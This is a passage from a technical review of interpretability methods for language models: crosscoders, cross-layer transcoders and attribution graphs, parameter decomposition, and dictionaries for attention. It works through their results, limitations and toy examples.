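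The result depends on what is held equal. With the same total number of features, the crosscoder reached a much lower loss than the SAEs. With the same compute it did worse, and at large budgets it needed about twice as much compute to match them. The crosscoder needed far fewer active features to describe the entire model, but some of that difference comes from how features are counted, since a feature that persists through the model counts once in a crosscoder and up to 18 times in the SAEs. These results are good evidence that the layers hold a lot of redundant content, but much weaker evidence that layers form features jointly.

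Variants that used less compute did not change the overall result. When each feature could cover only a window of neighbouring layers, the loss moved fairly steadily from the SAE value to the crosscoder value as the window widened, and no width gave an unusually good tradeoff between loss and compute. Weakly causal crosscoders were slightly more compute-efficient than acausal ones, but needed three to four times as many features for the same performance.

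In the note's random sample of 50 features, most had their largest decoder norm at one layer and smaller norms on either side. Some norms dropped abruptly away from the peak, but many declined gradually, and a good number of features had substantial norms at most or all layers. The features' directions were far more stable from layer to layer than chance would predict, but still changed a lot, even where the norms stayed large.

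A second experiment suggests one source of the drift. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder on the residual stream just before an MLP and on that MLP's output. Many features appeared in both places, but a feature's direction in one was only weakly related to its direction in the other. MLPs seem to relay many features in a new direction without changing their meaning. That would also help explain why the single dictionary of Lawson and colleagues often failed to track features across layers.

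If several layers built a feature together, we would expect its decoder norm to rise gradually. But Lindsey and colleagues point out that the norm could also rise this way if one layer produced the feature on its own and the next amplified it, and that circuit analysis would be needed to tell the two cases apart. A later review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), is less careful and describes crosscoders as distinguishing features that persist unchanged from those that the network actively modifies.

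### Which layers a feature depends on

Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, argue that standard crosscoders largely fail at finding features that span layers. They trained crosscoders with 16,384 features on eight middle layers of four small models, from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B, and compared two measures of spread. For a given feature, let N_l be the decoder norm at layer l. Then

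norm coherence = Σ_l N_l / max_l N_l.

With eight layers this runs from 1, if the feature writes to a single layer, to 8, if it writes equally to all of them. The second measure has the same form but uses the encoder's behaviour. Let z(x) be the feature's activation on input x, and z(x without l) its activation when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of layer l. Then

S_l = average of |z(x) − z(x without l)| / z(x)

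functional coherence = Σ_l S_l / max_l S_l.

A tiny constant in the denominator of S_l prevents division by zero. Suppose zeroing one layer lowers a feature's activation by 80%, and zeroing any of the other seven lowers it by 10%. The functional coherence is (0.8 + 7 × 0.1)/0.8 ≈ 1.9, so the feature depends on about two layers' worth of input. Its decoder norms could still be equal across all eight layers, which would give a norm coherence of 8.

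Real crosscoders came out much like this. On Pythia-410M the average norm coherence was above 7, while the average functional coherence was about 2.

The two measures can differ so much because the decoder has to write a feature at every layer where it is present, or the reconstruction gets worse. The encoder can detect the feature from whichever layer shows it most clearly, without using the others. Decoder norms are therefore a reasonable guide to where a feature is present, but they are not evidence that the feature draws on information from many layers. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu et al., 2025) used decoder norms as a guide to presence in crosscoders that cover 32 snapshots of one model during training instead of several layers, and checked with linear probes that the norms tracked feature strength.

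We would also expect low functional coherence from a good unit for a persistent feature, because if the same information is available at eight layers, reading it from one is enough. So low coherence alone doesn't show that the crosscoder has missed anything.

Other weaknesses of crosscoders are harder to excuse. Demou and colleagues took six text classification tasks, such as identifying a person's profession from a biography, and for each picked the single feature that best separated the classes. On the three larger models, standard crosscoders had average F1 scores (which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 100) of 47 to 51, compared with about 65 for per-layer SAEs. On GPT-2 Small, crosscoders were slightly ahead, at 67.6 against 65.7. Standard crosscoders also had the largest reconstruction error on all four models. GPT-4o-mini judged that only 128 to 405 features in each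 crosscoder tracked a meaning, while thousands tracked surface patterns such as digits or punctuation.

### Factorized masked crosscoders

Demou and colleagues trace the problem to two gaps in the training setup. Each layer has its own encoder and decoder matrices, and nothing connects a feature's weights at one layer to its weights at the next. The loss also doesn't favor a feature that uses many layers over one that uses a single layer.

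Their factorized masked crosscoder, or fmxcoder, addresses the first gap by building all the weights from shared parts. The encoder weights form a three-dimensional array, with one entry for every combination of activation dimension j, feature i and layer l. A standard crosscoder learns each entry separately. An fmxcoder learns a small matrix for each dimension, each feature and each layer, and computes the entry as

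E(j, i, l) = Tr( G¹_j G²_i G³_l ),

where Tr is the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The decoder has the same structure. An update to one layer's small matrix changes the weights of every feature at that layer, and an update to one feature's matrix changes its weights at every layer. In the main experiments the total number of parameters matched that of the standard crosscoder.

Random masking addresses the second gap. During training, each layer's input has a 5% chance of being replaced with zeros, independently for each token, but the crosscoder must still reconstruct all eight layers. About a third of tokens lose at least one layer. A feature that relies on a single layer fails whenever that layer is missing, so training favours features that can also use the others.

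Neither change alone raised functional coherence much, but together they roughly doubled it, to about four layers out of eight. The most coherent features tended to track concepts. A feature for US states and cities scored 6.9 and one for negative words such as "regret" and "despise" scored 7.0, while a digit detector scored 1.0. On Gemma 2 2B, the number of features that GPT-4o-mini judged semantic rose from 405 to 3,319.

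The results for Pythia-410M separate the effects of the two changes:

| Dictionary | Average F1 | Cosine similarity of reconstruction | Average functional coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer SAE | 65.0 | 0.936 | does not apply |
| Standard crosscoder | 47.4 | 0.870 | about 2 |
| Factorized, no masking | 74.3 | 0.928 | about 2 |
| Factorized and masked | 68.1 | 0.926 | about 4 |

Factorization produced most of the improvement in classification and reconstruction but did not change functional coherence. Adding masking raised coherence and lowered the classification score, and varying the amount of masking produced the same trade-off. The poor scores of standard crosscoders are therefore unlikely to come mainly from their features' reliance on one or two layers. Independent weights for each layer seem to make crosscoders hard to train well.

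The main results come from one training run per variant, and Demou and colleagues did not test deeper stacks or much larger dictionaries. The comparison of functional coherence is also slightly unfair to standard crosscoders, because the test feeds them zeros for a whole layer. Such inputs were common when training masked crosscoders but never occurred when training standard ones.

A more basic limitation is that masking favours redundant features. A feature scores well if it can still detect its concept with one layer missing, which it can do by reading eight copies of the same information. In the scattered AND gate, each layer holds information the others lack. A good dictionary for the gate would also have high functional coherence, because its activation would depend on every layer. The measure therefore can't distinguish a concept the model has copied eight times from one it has assembled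 from eight pieces.

### Copied, rotated or distributed

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, likewise distinguishes features that persist across layers from features that several layers form jointly, and finds the evidence from crosscoders compatible with both. To tell the two apart, researchers need to establish what each layer contributes.

It helps to rule out copying and rotation first. In *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering*, Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin (2026) train the sparse code at each layer to predict the sparse code at the next, starting from the output and working backwards. They then measure how strongly each feature's decoder vector activates each encoder vector one layer up. If the model copies or rotates a feature, most of that feature's connection strength should go to one or a few features in the next layer. Across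 eight models, their features matched between neighbouring layers better than those from the other methods they tried, including crosscoders. But the training objective rewards this kind of match, so they warn against treating it as independent evidence and rely mainly on interventions and ablations. The connection strengths also don't depend on which features are active on a given input. A chain of strong one-to-one matches would still be a good reason to suspect a copy, while a feature with many weak sources in several layers would be a better candidate for joint formation.

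The decisive tests would intervene on the language model. If twelve MLPs seem to build a feature together, researchers could subtract only the first MLP's contribution from what the other eleven read. In the scattered AND gate, the other eleven would write exactly what they wrote before. If they were instead relaying or amplifying the first MLP's output, in the same direction or a rotated one, their contributions would shrink or disappear.

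Passing this test would show that the layers work in parallel, but all twelve could still be computing the same thing. A second test would examine each layer's contribution separately. In the toy example, the neuron in layer 1 responds identically to "A and B" and to "A and C", and only the sum over layers separates the two. If each MLP's output already distinguished them, the layers' contributions would be redundant. Real cases may well fall in between, with some layers contributing new information and others repeating it.

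None of the crosscoder experiments described here includes these tests. Demou and colleagues, for instance, mask the crosscoder's input but do not change the language model.

Finally, the model has to use the result. Hänni and colleagues prove that one can read off the AND of any pair of inputs from a sufficiently wide MLP with random weights, as long as few inputs are on at once. A probe that combines neurons from twelve layers could therefore find "A and B" in a network that never learned to compute it. To show that the model uses the feature, researchers would have to remove the combined signal and find that some later component behaves differently.

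## Tracing computation across layers with transcoders and weight decompositions

A crosscoder can show that several layers hold the same feature, but not which features produce which others. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) adds those connections. Its features replace the MLP neurons, so researchers can trace an answer back through the features to the words of the prompt. Parameter decomposition, a newer approach, splits the weights into parts and aims to identify which ones the model needs for each token.

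### How a cross-layer transcoder works

Each CLT feature reads the residual stream just before one layer's MLP and can write to the output of that MLP and of every later one. In the version of Ameisen and colleagues, with x(l) for the residual stream at layer l and y(l) for the output of the layer's MLP,

a(l) = JumpReLU( W_enc(l) x(l) )

ŷ(l) = W_dec(1→l) a(1) + W_dec(2→l) a(2) + … + W_dec(l→l) a(l)

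Here a(l) holds the activations of the features at layer l, and ŷ(l) is the reconstruction of y(l). JumpReLU keeps a number that exceeds a threshold and replaces anything lower with zero. In a 40-layer model, a feature at layer 10 has one encoder vector and 31 decoder vectors, one for each MLP from layer 10 upwards. Training minimises

loss = Σ_l ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ Σ_l Σ_i tanh( c · ‖d_i(l)‖ · a_i(l) ),

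where d_i(l) stands for all the decoder vectors of feature i at layer l, joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The tanh function roughly equals its input when the input is small and levels off at 1 when it is large. For strongly active features, the penalty therefore comes close to a plain count of active features, and giving a feature one more decoder vector costs almost nothing.

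Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small production model that Anthropic released in 2024. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token, and an error of about 21.7%.

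### From a replacement model to an attribution graph

Replacing every MLP output with the CLT's reconstruction gives a replacement model. Its attention heads still run, but on a slightly wrong residual stream, so errors build up from layer to layer. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. The test was hard because it used only prompts that the original model answered correctly with less than 80% confidence.

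A match on half of the prompts is not enough to explain a particular answer, so Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. They run the original model once and record its attention patterns, the denominators its normalisation layers use to rescale vectors, and the error the CLT makes in each MLP output at each position. The local model reuses the recorded patterns and denominators and adds the errors back in, which guarantees that its output matches the original's exactly.

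Freezing these quantities makes influence easy to calculate, because the only nonlinear steps left are the thresholds of the features. The direct effect of a source feature s on a target feature t is

edge(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t),

where a_s is the activation of s, and w(s→t) adds up every route from the decoder vectors of s to the encoder vector of t. Some routes go straight up the residual stream. Others pass through the OV circuits of attention heads, scaled by the recorded attention weights. Suppose a "Texas" feature has activation 3 and w = 0.5 to a "say Austin" feature. The edge is then 1.5. If a "say a capital" feature contributes another 1.0 and the CLT's errors contribute 0.5, the input to "say Austin" is exactly 3.0, and we can see where all of it came from.

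These edges form an attribution graph, whose nodes are the active features at each position, the prompt tokens, the CLT's errors and the most likely outputs. Error nodes influence other nodes but have no inputs, so any path traced back to one stops there. Even a short prompt can have millions of edges. Automatic pruning removes about nine in ten nodes but loses roughly 20% of the behaviour explained, and the researchers then group similar features by hand.

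### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which the model completes with "Austin". It could do this in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised a direct link between the two cities.

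The graph contains both an indirect and a direct path from "Dallas" to "say Austin". On the indirect path, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "say a capital" features to activate "say Austin".

To check the two-step path, they intervened on Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened "Texas" but left "say a capital" largely unaffected, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "say a capital", the model completed the sentence with something other than a capital. They then replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from a matching prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

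The change in the answer is the strongest part of this evidence. The intervention holds activations in place up to a chosen layer, so any effects on features below that layer agree with the graph automatically. The final answer was not constrained in this way, and it changed to match the new state. That would be hard to explain if the model relied only on the direct link from Dallas to Austin.

### What frozen attention leaves out

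In the earlier example, "Marie lives in Lyon, so she speaks", an attribution graph could show that a head's OV circuit carried "France" from "Lyon" to "speaks" and how much this contributed to the prediction "French". It could not show why the head attended to "Lyon" rather than "Marie", because it treats attention weights as fixed and so leaves out the head's QK circuit.

Sometimes this omits the most important step. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again. The graph traces the model's prediction of "Sally" to the earlier "Sally", but it doesn't show that a head attends to that token because "Aunt" came before it. Similarly, on a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the label "(B)" without showing how the model recognised 1945 as correct.

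Ameisen and colleagues also keep attention patterns fixed during feature interventions, so a feature that matters mainly because it redirects attention can look unimportant in both the graph and the intervention. They suspect this happened in a graph for a made-up acronym, where the word "National" had almost no influence. Other methods try to explain the attention patterns.

The graph also shows only active features, although the absence of a feature can matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that familiar names suppress, so explaining a confident wrong answer may require knowing why those features stayed off. When Ameisen and colleagues tried an obfuscated request for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so they couldn't trace why the model refused.

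### How complete the graphs are

Ameisen and colleagues summarise each graph with two scores. Completeness is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than from errors, weighted by each node's influence on the output. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt.

Completeness can be much higher than the replacement score. Suppose a token activates a feature, which activates a second feature, which promotes an answer, and 20% of the input at each of these three steps comes from errors. Completeness is then 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51. Removing the middle feature would leave two steps and raise the replacement score to 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

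On an example prompt, the CLT and separate per-layer transcoders, with 10 million features each, scored as follows:

| Method | Completeness | Replacement score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 |

The CLT and the per-layer transcoders have nearly the same completeness, so the CLT's higher replacement score probably comes mostly from shorter paths. For another example prompt, Ameisen and colleagues report average path lengths of 2.3 steps for the CLT and 3.7 for per-layer transcoders. Raising each completeness score to the power of the path length gives 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60 and 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40, which is close to the replacement scores in the table. This calculation is rough and mixes two prompts, but it shows that a high replacement score is good only if the steps missing from the shorter paths were redundant.

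*CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores than the 2025 work, with replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 for open CLTs on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, although these CLTs explain only about 70% to 80% of the variance. The models and prompts differ from those of 2025, so the higher scores don't measure progress directly. The graphs also still freeze attention. Training has become more practical, though, and the CLT for Llama, with 65,536 features in each of 16 layers, took 17 hours on a single machine with eight H100 processors.

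Agreement on the next token depends even more on the choice of prompts. *What Happens Inside Agent Memory* (2026) reports that a transcoder replacement for a 0.6-billion-parameter model agreed with the original 98.7% of the time. But those prompts came from a narrow set of memory tasks, while the 50% figure from 2025 comes from varied text chosen to exclude easy predictions.

None of these scores shows that the replacement computes its answers the same way the original does. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by perturbing both models. One layer later, the effects in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the mismatch grew considerably over further layers. The graph was better at predicting the strength of single connections. Its estimate of how strongly one feature influences another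 had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### When the transcoder skips a step

Cross-layer transcoders (CLTs) keep paths short by merging copies of a feature. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a path through seven "Copenhagen" features, and the CLT reduced this path to features in layer 1. The CLT graph is much easier to read, but it leaves out an interaction that the per-layer graph showed, in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthen each other over several layers. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model really uses this interaction, the CLT is unfaithful to it.

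A small network with weights set by hand shows that a CLT can also drop a step the computation depends on. The network has two MLP layers and four inputs, each either +1 or −1, and it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d). The first layer handles the XORs:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1), g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

Exactly one of e and f is 1 if a and b differ, and both are 0 if they are equal. The pair g and h does the same for c and d. The second layer then computes

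i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1),

which is 1 if both XORs are true and 0 otherwise. All nine quantities have their own directions in the residual stream, so nothing is in superposition and the true circuit has exactly two steps.

Researchers trained a CLT on all 16 possible inputs, with 32 features available at each layer. It reconstructed both MLP outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table. Four of them each detected one of the inputs for which the answer is 1, and wrote both the intermediate results (e, f, g and h) and the final answer. A graph based on this CLT would show the answer coming straight from the inputs, with no contribution from the intermediate results. Per-layer transcoders trained on the same network captured the second step.

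The sparsity penalty explains why. Suppose both XORs are true, so that two first-layer neurons and the second-layer neuron each output 1. A CLT that keeps the second step needs at least two active features, one that writes the two intermediate results with a decoder of length √2 and one that writes the answer with a decoder of length 1. The shortcut needs one feature that writes all three, with a joint decoder length of √3. While tanh is still roughly linear, the penalties are proportional to √2 + 1 ≈ 2.41 and √3 ≈ 1.73. Once tanh has levelled off, they are about 2 and 1. The shortcut has the lower penalty in both cases, and since both versions reconstruct the outputs perfectly, it also has the lower total loss.

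An obvious fix is to add up the lengths of each layer's decoder vectors instead of taking the length of the joined vector. The shortcut's penalty is then also √2 + 1, so it has no advantage while tanh is roughly linear. One user of the method briefly tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 and reported little difference in how the active features were spread over layers, possibly because tanh still penalizes one strongly active feature less than two. The fix also loses the advantage that joined decoder vectors have for faint features spread over several MLPs.

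Another reader asked whether the shortcut matters if it gives the right answers, and suggested looking for inputs on which it fails. Such inputs are easy to find for a simplified version of the lookup table with four features, such as ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3). Let a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1. The original network computes e = 2 and f = g = h = 0, so it returns i = 1, while the lookup table returns 0. The network and the table also disagree on ordinary inputs if we block the second layer from reading e, f, g and h. That changes the network's answer but shouldn't affect anything that computes the answer directly from the inputs. So the missing step leads to wrong predictions about new inputs and about interventions.

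How often this happens in language models is less certain. On GPT-2 Small, CLTs had more than three times as many active features at the first layer as at later ones, while per-layer transcoders trained on the combined loss of all layers had similar numbers at every layer. In CLT graphs of Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the contribution to the answer came from the first two layers, while in per-layer graphs it was spread fairly evenly across layers. Either early shortcuts or the legitimate merging of repeated features would produce this concentration in early layers.

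The most detailed case is Gemma's recitation of the MIT software licence, in which "sell" follows a list of verbs such as "publish" and "distribute". Per-layer transcoders found a group of features that responds to lists of present-tense verbs. It fired on 11 of 20 new texts with such lists and on none of 20 control texts. Suppressing these features changed the prediction from "sell" to "selling". The CLT graph had no counterpart, which made it look as if the model had memorised the licence. Suppressing the features also changed verb forms in an invented licence, so the model seems to use them beyond this one text. But, as another reader objected, this CLT might have missed one group of features for an ordinary reason, and nobody knows the true circuit.

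A CLT graph that omits an intermediate step is therefore weak evidence that the model omits it. The Dallas graph is stronger evidence that the model uses an intermediate step, because it contained the intermediate "Texas" features and changing them changed the answer.

### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

Transcoders approximate an MLP with a wider, sparser network, which is free to do the job differently. Parameter decomposition avoids this by splitting up the model's own weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as

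W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + u_C v_Cᵀ + Δ,

where Δ is a small remainder. Each product u_c v_cᵀ is a subcomponent that reads one direction, v_c, and writes one direction, u_c. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, which leaves room for superposition. Subcomponents from different matrices and layers can be grouped into a larger component.

A matrix can be split like this in endless ways, so the method looks for a split in which the model needs few subcomponents at a time. For each token, an auxiliary network estimates the causal importance of every subcomponent, a number g between 0 and 1. The training procedure then multiplies each subcomponent by a factor m between g and 1, so a subcomponent with g = 1 stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be removed, kept or scaled down by any amount. The procedure always treats the remainder as unimportant. If the estimates are right,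 the model's output should hardly change whichever factors the procedure picks.

The loss has five terms. Two penalise changes in the output, one when the factors are chosen at random and one when an adversary chooses them to change the output as much as possible. A third keeps the importance values low, and a fourth discourages subcomponents that are important on many tokens, since these may combine unrelated jobs. The last keeps Δ small.

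Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to the score for "her" and another subtracts 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a method that only tests removing all the supposedly unimportant subcomponents at once could wrongly discard them. An adversary can remove just one of them, which changes the score by 5 and reveals the mistake.

### From toy models to a language model

Earlier versions of the method worked on toy models whose mechanisms were known in advance, including some in superposition and some that did not line up with single neurons, heads or layers. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) recovered these mechanisms better than its predecessor and handled slightly larger networks. Bushnaq and colleagues were the first to decompose a whole language model, a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They decomposed the 28 million parameters outside the embeddings and found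 about 10,000 subcomponents in use, with an average of 205 used for a given token.

The subcomponents describe the model fairly well but not completely. The original model's prediction loss is 2.71. With all subcomponents switched on and Δ removed, the loss is 2.72, and with only the important ones it is between 2.94 and 3.02, depending on the cutoff. A loss of 3.02 matches that of the original model after 8% of its training. The estimates of importance also fail when an adversary searches long enough for harmful factors. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps and 40.2 after 320. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think perfect robustness is desirable, since an adversary can exploit random interference, but they expect that much more robustness is achievable.

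At the same sparsity, subcomponents preserved the model's predictions better than per-layer or cross-layer transcoders when each method used its usual training objective, but they had no clear lead when the objectives matched. Subcomponents held up better than transcoders as the number of components grew. When Bushnaq and colleagues made eight times as many subcomponents available, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas larger transcoders kept splitting their features into narrower ones.

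Accounting for the adversary also made a circuit much larger. On "The princess lost her crown", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents on their own raised that to 0.895. They form two pathways, one that carries femaleness forward from "princess" and one that predicts a pronoun after "lost". But when an adversary could partly restore the other subcomponents, the probability fell below 0.0005. A circuit that accounted for the adversary needed 150 subcomponents. The six can produce the answer, but the model also relies on many others, some of which suppress competing predictions. Attribution graphs from CLTs don't undergo this kind of test.

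### Whether the weights reveal new mechanisms

The best candidates are in attention, where MLP transcoders have no features. Several heads in the model's second layer attend to recent tokens. Most of this behaviour comes from one query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each with weights in several heads. Removing the interaction between the two destroyed the attention to recent tokens in every head that had it. Researchers studying the heads one at a time would have found several partial mechanisms instead of the single one visible in the decomposition.

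A second example involves attention in two layers. After "< u , v", the model predicts the closing bracket ">" with probability 0.547. One attention layer brings information about the opening bracket to "v". That information helps to trigger a query for an opening delimiter in the next layer, whose attention then brings over more detail about the delimiter's type. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed what the later layer's attention added at "v", the probability of ">" fell to 0.02, while that of ")" rose from 0.079 to 0.279. The model could still predict a closing bracket, but not the right type. A graph with frozen attention could show both transfers, but not that the earlier one helped to cause the later one.

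The case is weaker for MLPs, where Bushnaq and colleagues don't show a mechanism that transcoders missed. Their graphs also trace influence without showing how subcomponents combine inside a neuron's nonlinear function, and these interactions can matter a lot. In *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one MLP preserved about 10% of the performance that the full crosscoder reconstruction recovered.

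Mechanisms that span layers also remain difficult, because each subcomponent lies in a single matrix and a separate clustering step has to join those that belong together. Clustering did produce a component for left angle brackets with parts in two attention layers, but Bushnaq and colleagues rarely used it in their analysis. It joins only subcomponents that are important at the same position, so it can miss a circuit whose parts act on different tokens. A clustering that assigns each subcomponent to only one component also could not represent the scattered AND gate, whose neurons are shared between many pairs of inputs.

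Finally, the method separates mechanisms by when the model uses them. In an online discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, one of the authors points out that it can find a mechanism that is active on almost every token, such as the query and key pair for recent tokens. But the method would have trouble telling circuits apart if a layer contained many that were all in use at every position of every text. Circuits that broadcast information at every token could be an example.

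## Computation inside attention

The clearest new mechanisms found with parameter decomposition are in attention, which most of the dictionaries described so far leave out. As in the bracket example, an SAE or a transcoder can have units for a head's output and for how the model uses it, but not for the computation that determines which positions the head attends to.

These dictionaries also don't show how much each head contributes to a feature. Head outputs add up in the residual stream, so an SAE there receives the same vector whether one head wrote a feature or nine heads each wrote part of it. The dictionaries would therefore not identify any heads that relay the contents of a workspace.

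### More functions than heads

Attention superposition is the hypothesis that a layer's heads perform more functions than there are heads, much as neurons can store more features than there are neurons. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) calls each function an attention unit, meaning one interpretable rule for which tokens to attend to and what to move from them. If the hypothesis is right, one head can take part in several units, each of which can be shared by several heads.

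A toy case with two heads and three functions shows how this could work. The model has to register whether the text so far contains a name, a price or a date. Each head can write only one number, which is 1 if it finds a token it attends to and 0 otherwise. Head 1 attends to names and dates, and head 2 attends to prices and dates. Three neurons in the next MLP read the two numbers, h₁ and h₂:

name = ReLU(h₁ − h₂), price = ReLU(h₂ − h₁), date = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

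| Text contains | h₁ | h₂ | Name | Price | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none of these | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a name | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| a price | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a date | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| a name and a price | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Neither head can identify dates alone, because head 1 writes the same number for a date as for a name, and head 2 writes the same number for a date as for a price. A researcher who studied only head 1 would conclude that it detects names and dates, and would miss the circuit that detects only dates. The last row shows that a name and a price together look like a date, so the arrangement works only if names and prices rarely occur together.

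The toy example depends on each head writing a single number, but in many models a real head writes a vector that can vary along 64 or 128 independent directions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) points out that one head can therefore perform several unrelated functions and write each result in its own direction. Later components can then tell the results apart without help from other heads. A neuron can't do this because it writes in only one direction.

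Luger and colleagues found a head with several functions in Claude 3.5 Haiku, using an interactive tool for browsing what heads do across many texts. This head attends from the end of a year to its beginning (from "776" to "1" in 1776), from the second part of a long word to the first, and from one line break to the previous one. Its queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours. They don't know whether superposition is involved. A head that does several things is therefore weak evidence for superposition, and a function that appears only when several heads are considered together would be stronger evidence.

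### Dictionaries for what attention writes

The first dictionaries for attention, from 2024, were ordinary SAEs trained on an attention layer's output at one position. That output is a sum over heads and earlier positions, so researchers can split a feature's activation the same way to see which head and token it came from. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* applied this to sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a bag to", which a model completes with "Mary". Earlier work had suggested that the model tracks the positions of the names. The SAE features showed that it tracks whether a name comes before or after "and".

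In *Progress on Attention*, an informal 2025 update from Anthropic's interpretability team, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues also trained SAEs of this kind. Many of the features were interpretable, including features for induction, in which a model continues a sequence that occurred earlier in the text. Adding them to attribution graphs helped less than the team had expected, because the new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess. These SAEs also receive the output after the head has attended, so they can't explain the attention pattern.

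The update divides the study of attention into six questions. Two are about whether functions are spread over several heads or several layers, and two are about how many dimensions the OV and QK circuits need for one function. The other two are whether the position a head attends to is linked to the information it moves, and how attention patterns form.

To study the spread over heads, Jermyn and colleagues built multi-token transcoders, which predict an attention layer's output from the residual stream at all positions. In simplified form, feature i works like this:

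f_i(j) = ReLU(w_i · x_j + b_i)

g_i(t) = Σ_h c_ih Σ_j A_h(t, j) f_i(j)

The encoder w_i detects the feature at position j. The attention patterns A_h, taken from the original model, then carry it to position t, where a decoder writes it out with strength g_i(t). The learned weights c_ih determine how much the feature uses each head.

Jermyn and colleagues trained a dictionary with 100,000 features on an 18-layer model, and a second dictionary in which each feature could use only one head. The second needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated. They took this as moderate evidence for attention superposition. However, a dictionary limited to one head per feature could also need extra features without superposition. If three heads did roughly the same job with slightly different patterns, it would need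 about three features to describe that one function.

The test for representations spread across layers has a similar weakness. Jermyn and colleagues trained one SAE on the joined value vectors of layers 4 and 10, where they had found the clearest induction heads. It needed roughly half as many active features as two separate SAEs with the same error. They consider this significant evidence that attention representations span layers. But as in the crosscoder comparison, features that persist from one layer to the other could explain the reduction.

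### Low-rank sparse attention

Multi-token transcoders reuse the original attention patterns. Low-rank sparse attention (Lorsa), the method of He and colleagues, replaces an attention layer with thousands of small heads that learn their own patterns. Lorsa head h computes

z_h(t) = Σ_j A_h(t, j) (v_h · x_j),

where j runs over all positions up to t. It then adds z_h(t) times a vector o_h to the output. Because v_h and o_h are single vectors, each Lorsa head reads one direction and writes one direction. At each position only the K heads with the largest z_h(t) stay active, and training minimises the squared difference from the original layer's output. Pythia-160M has 12 heads per layer, which He and colleagues replaced with about 6,000 Lorsa heads, 64 of them active at a time. For Llama-3.1-8B they replaced 32 heads per layer with about 32,000, of which 128 were active.

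Lorsa recovered several kinds of heads that researchers already knew about, including ones that produce the next number in a series and ones that attend to the first token by default. It also split known functions into narrower ones. One Lorsa head performs induction only for the word "you", and its output comes almost equally from two of the original heads.

In Llama, He and colleagues found a family of Lorsa heads for arithmetic. On the prompt "36+62=", three heads fetch information about the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers that end in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers that end in 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 fits all three. Three more heads identify 62 in the same way.

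Other Lorsa heads in Llama attend from all later tokens in a sentence to words on one topic, such as the presidency. He and colleagues call these broadcasting heads and suggest that they keep the topic available so that later predictions fit it. The heads broadcast in the limited sense that they make one piece of information available at many positions, but finding them doesn't show that many different processes use that information.

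In Pythia-160M, He and colleagues counted how many original heads it took to account for 90% of each Lorsa head's output. About half of the Lorsa heads needed only one, a quarter needed two, an eighth needed three, and the rest needed more. The paper's main text gives a lower figure for the share of Lorsa heads spread over several original heads, about 25%. The 90% threshold is also strict, since a Lorsa head that gets 85% of its output from one original head still counts as spread over several.

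Lorsa explains the QK side less well. Groups of 64 Lorsa heads in Pythia, and 128 in Llama, share their queries and keys, so each group closely resembles an ordinary head with sparse outputs. When He and colleagues gave the queries and keys fewer dimensions than in the original heads, performance dropped sharply and most Lorsa heads stayed inactive.

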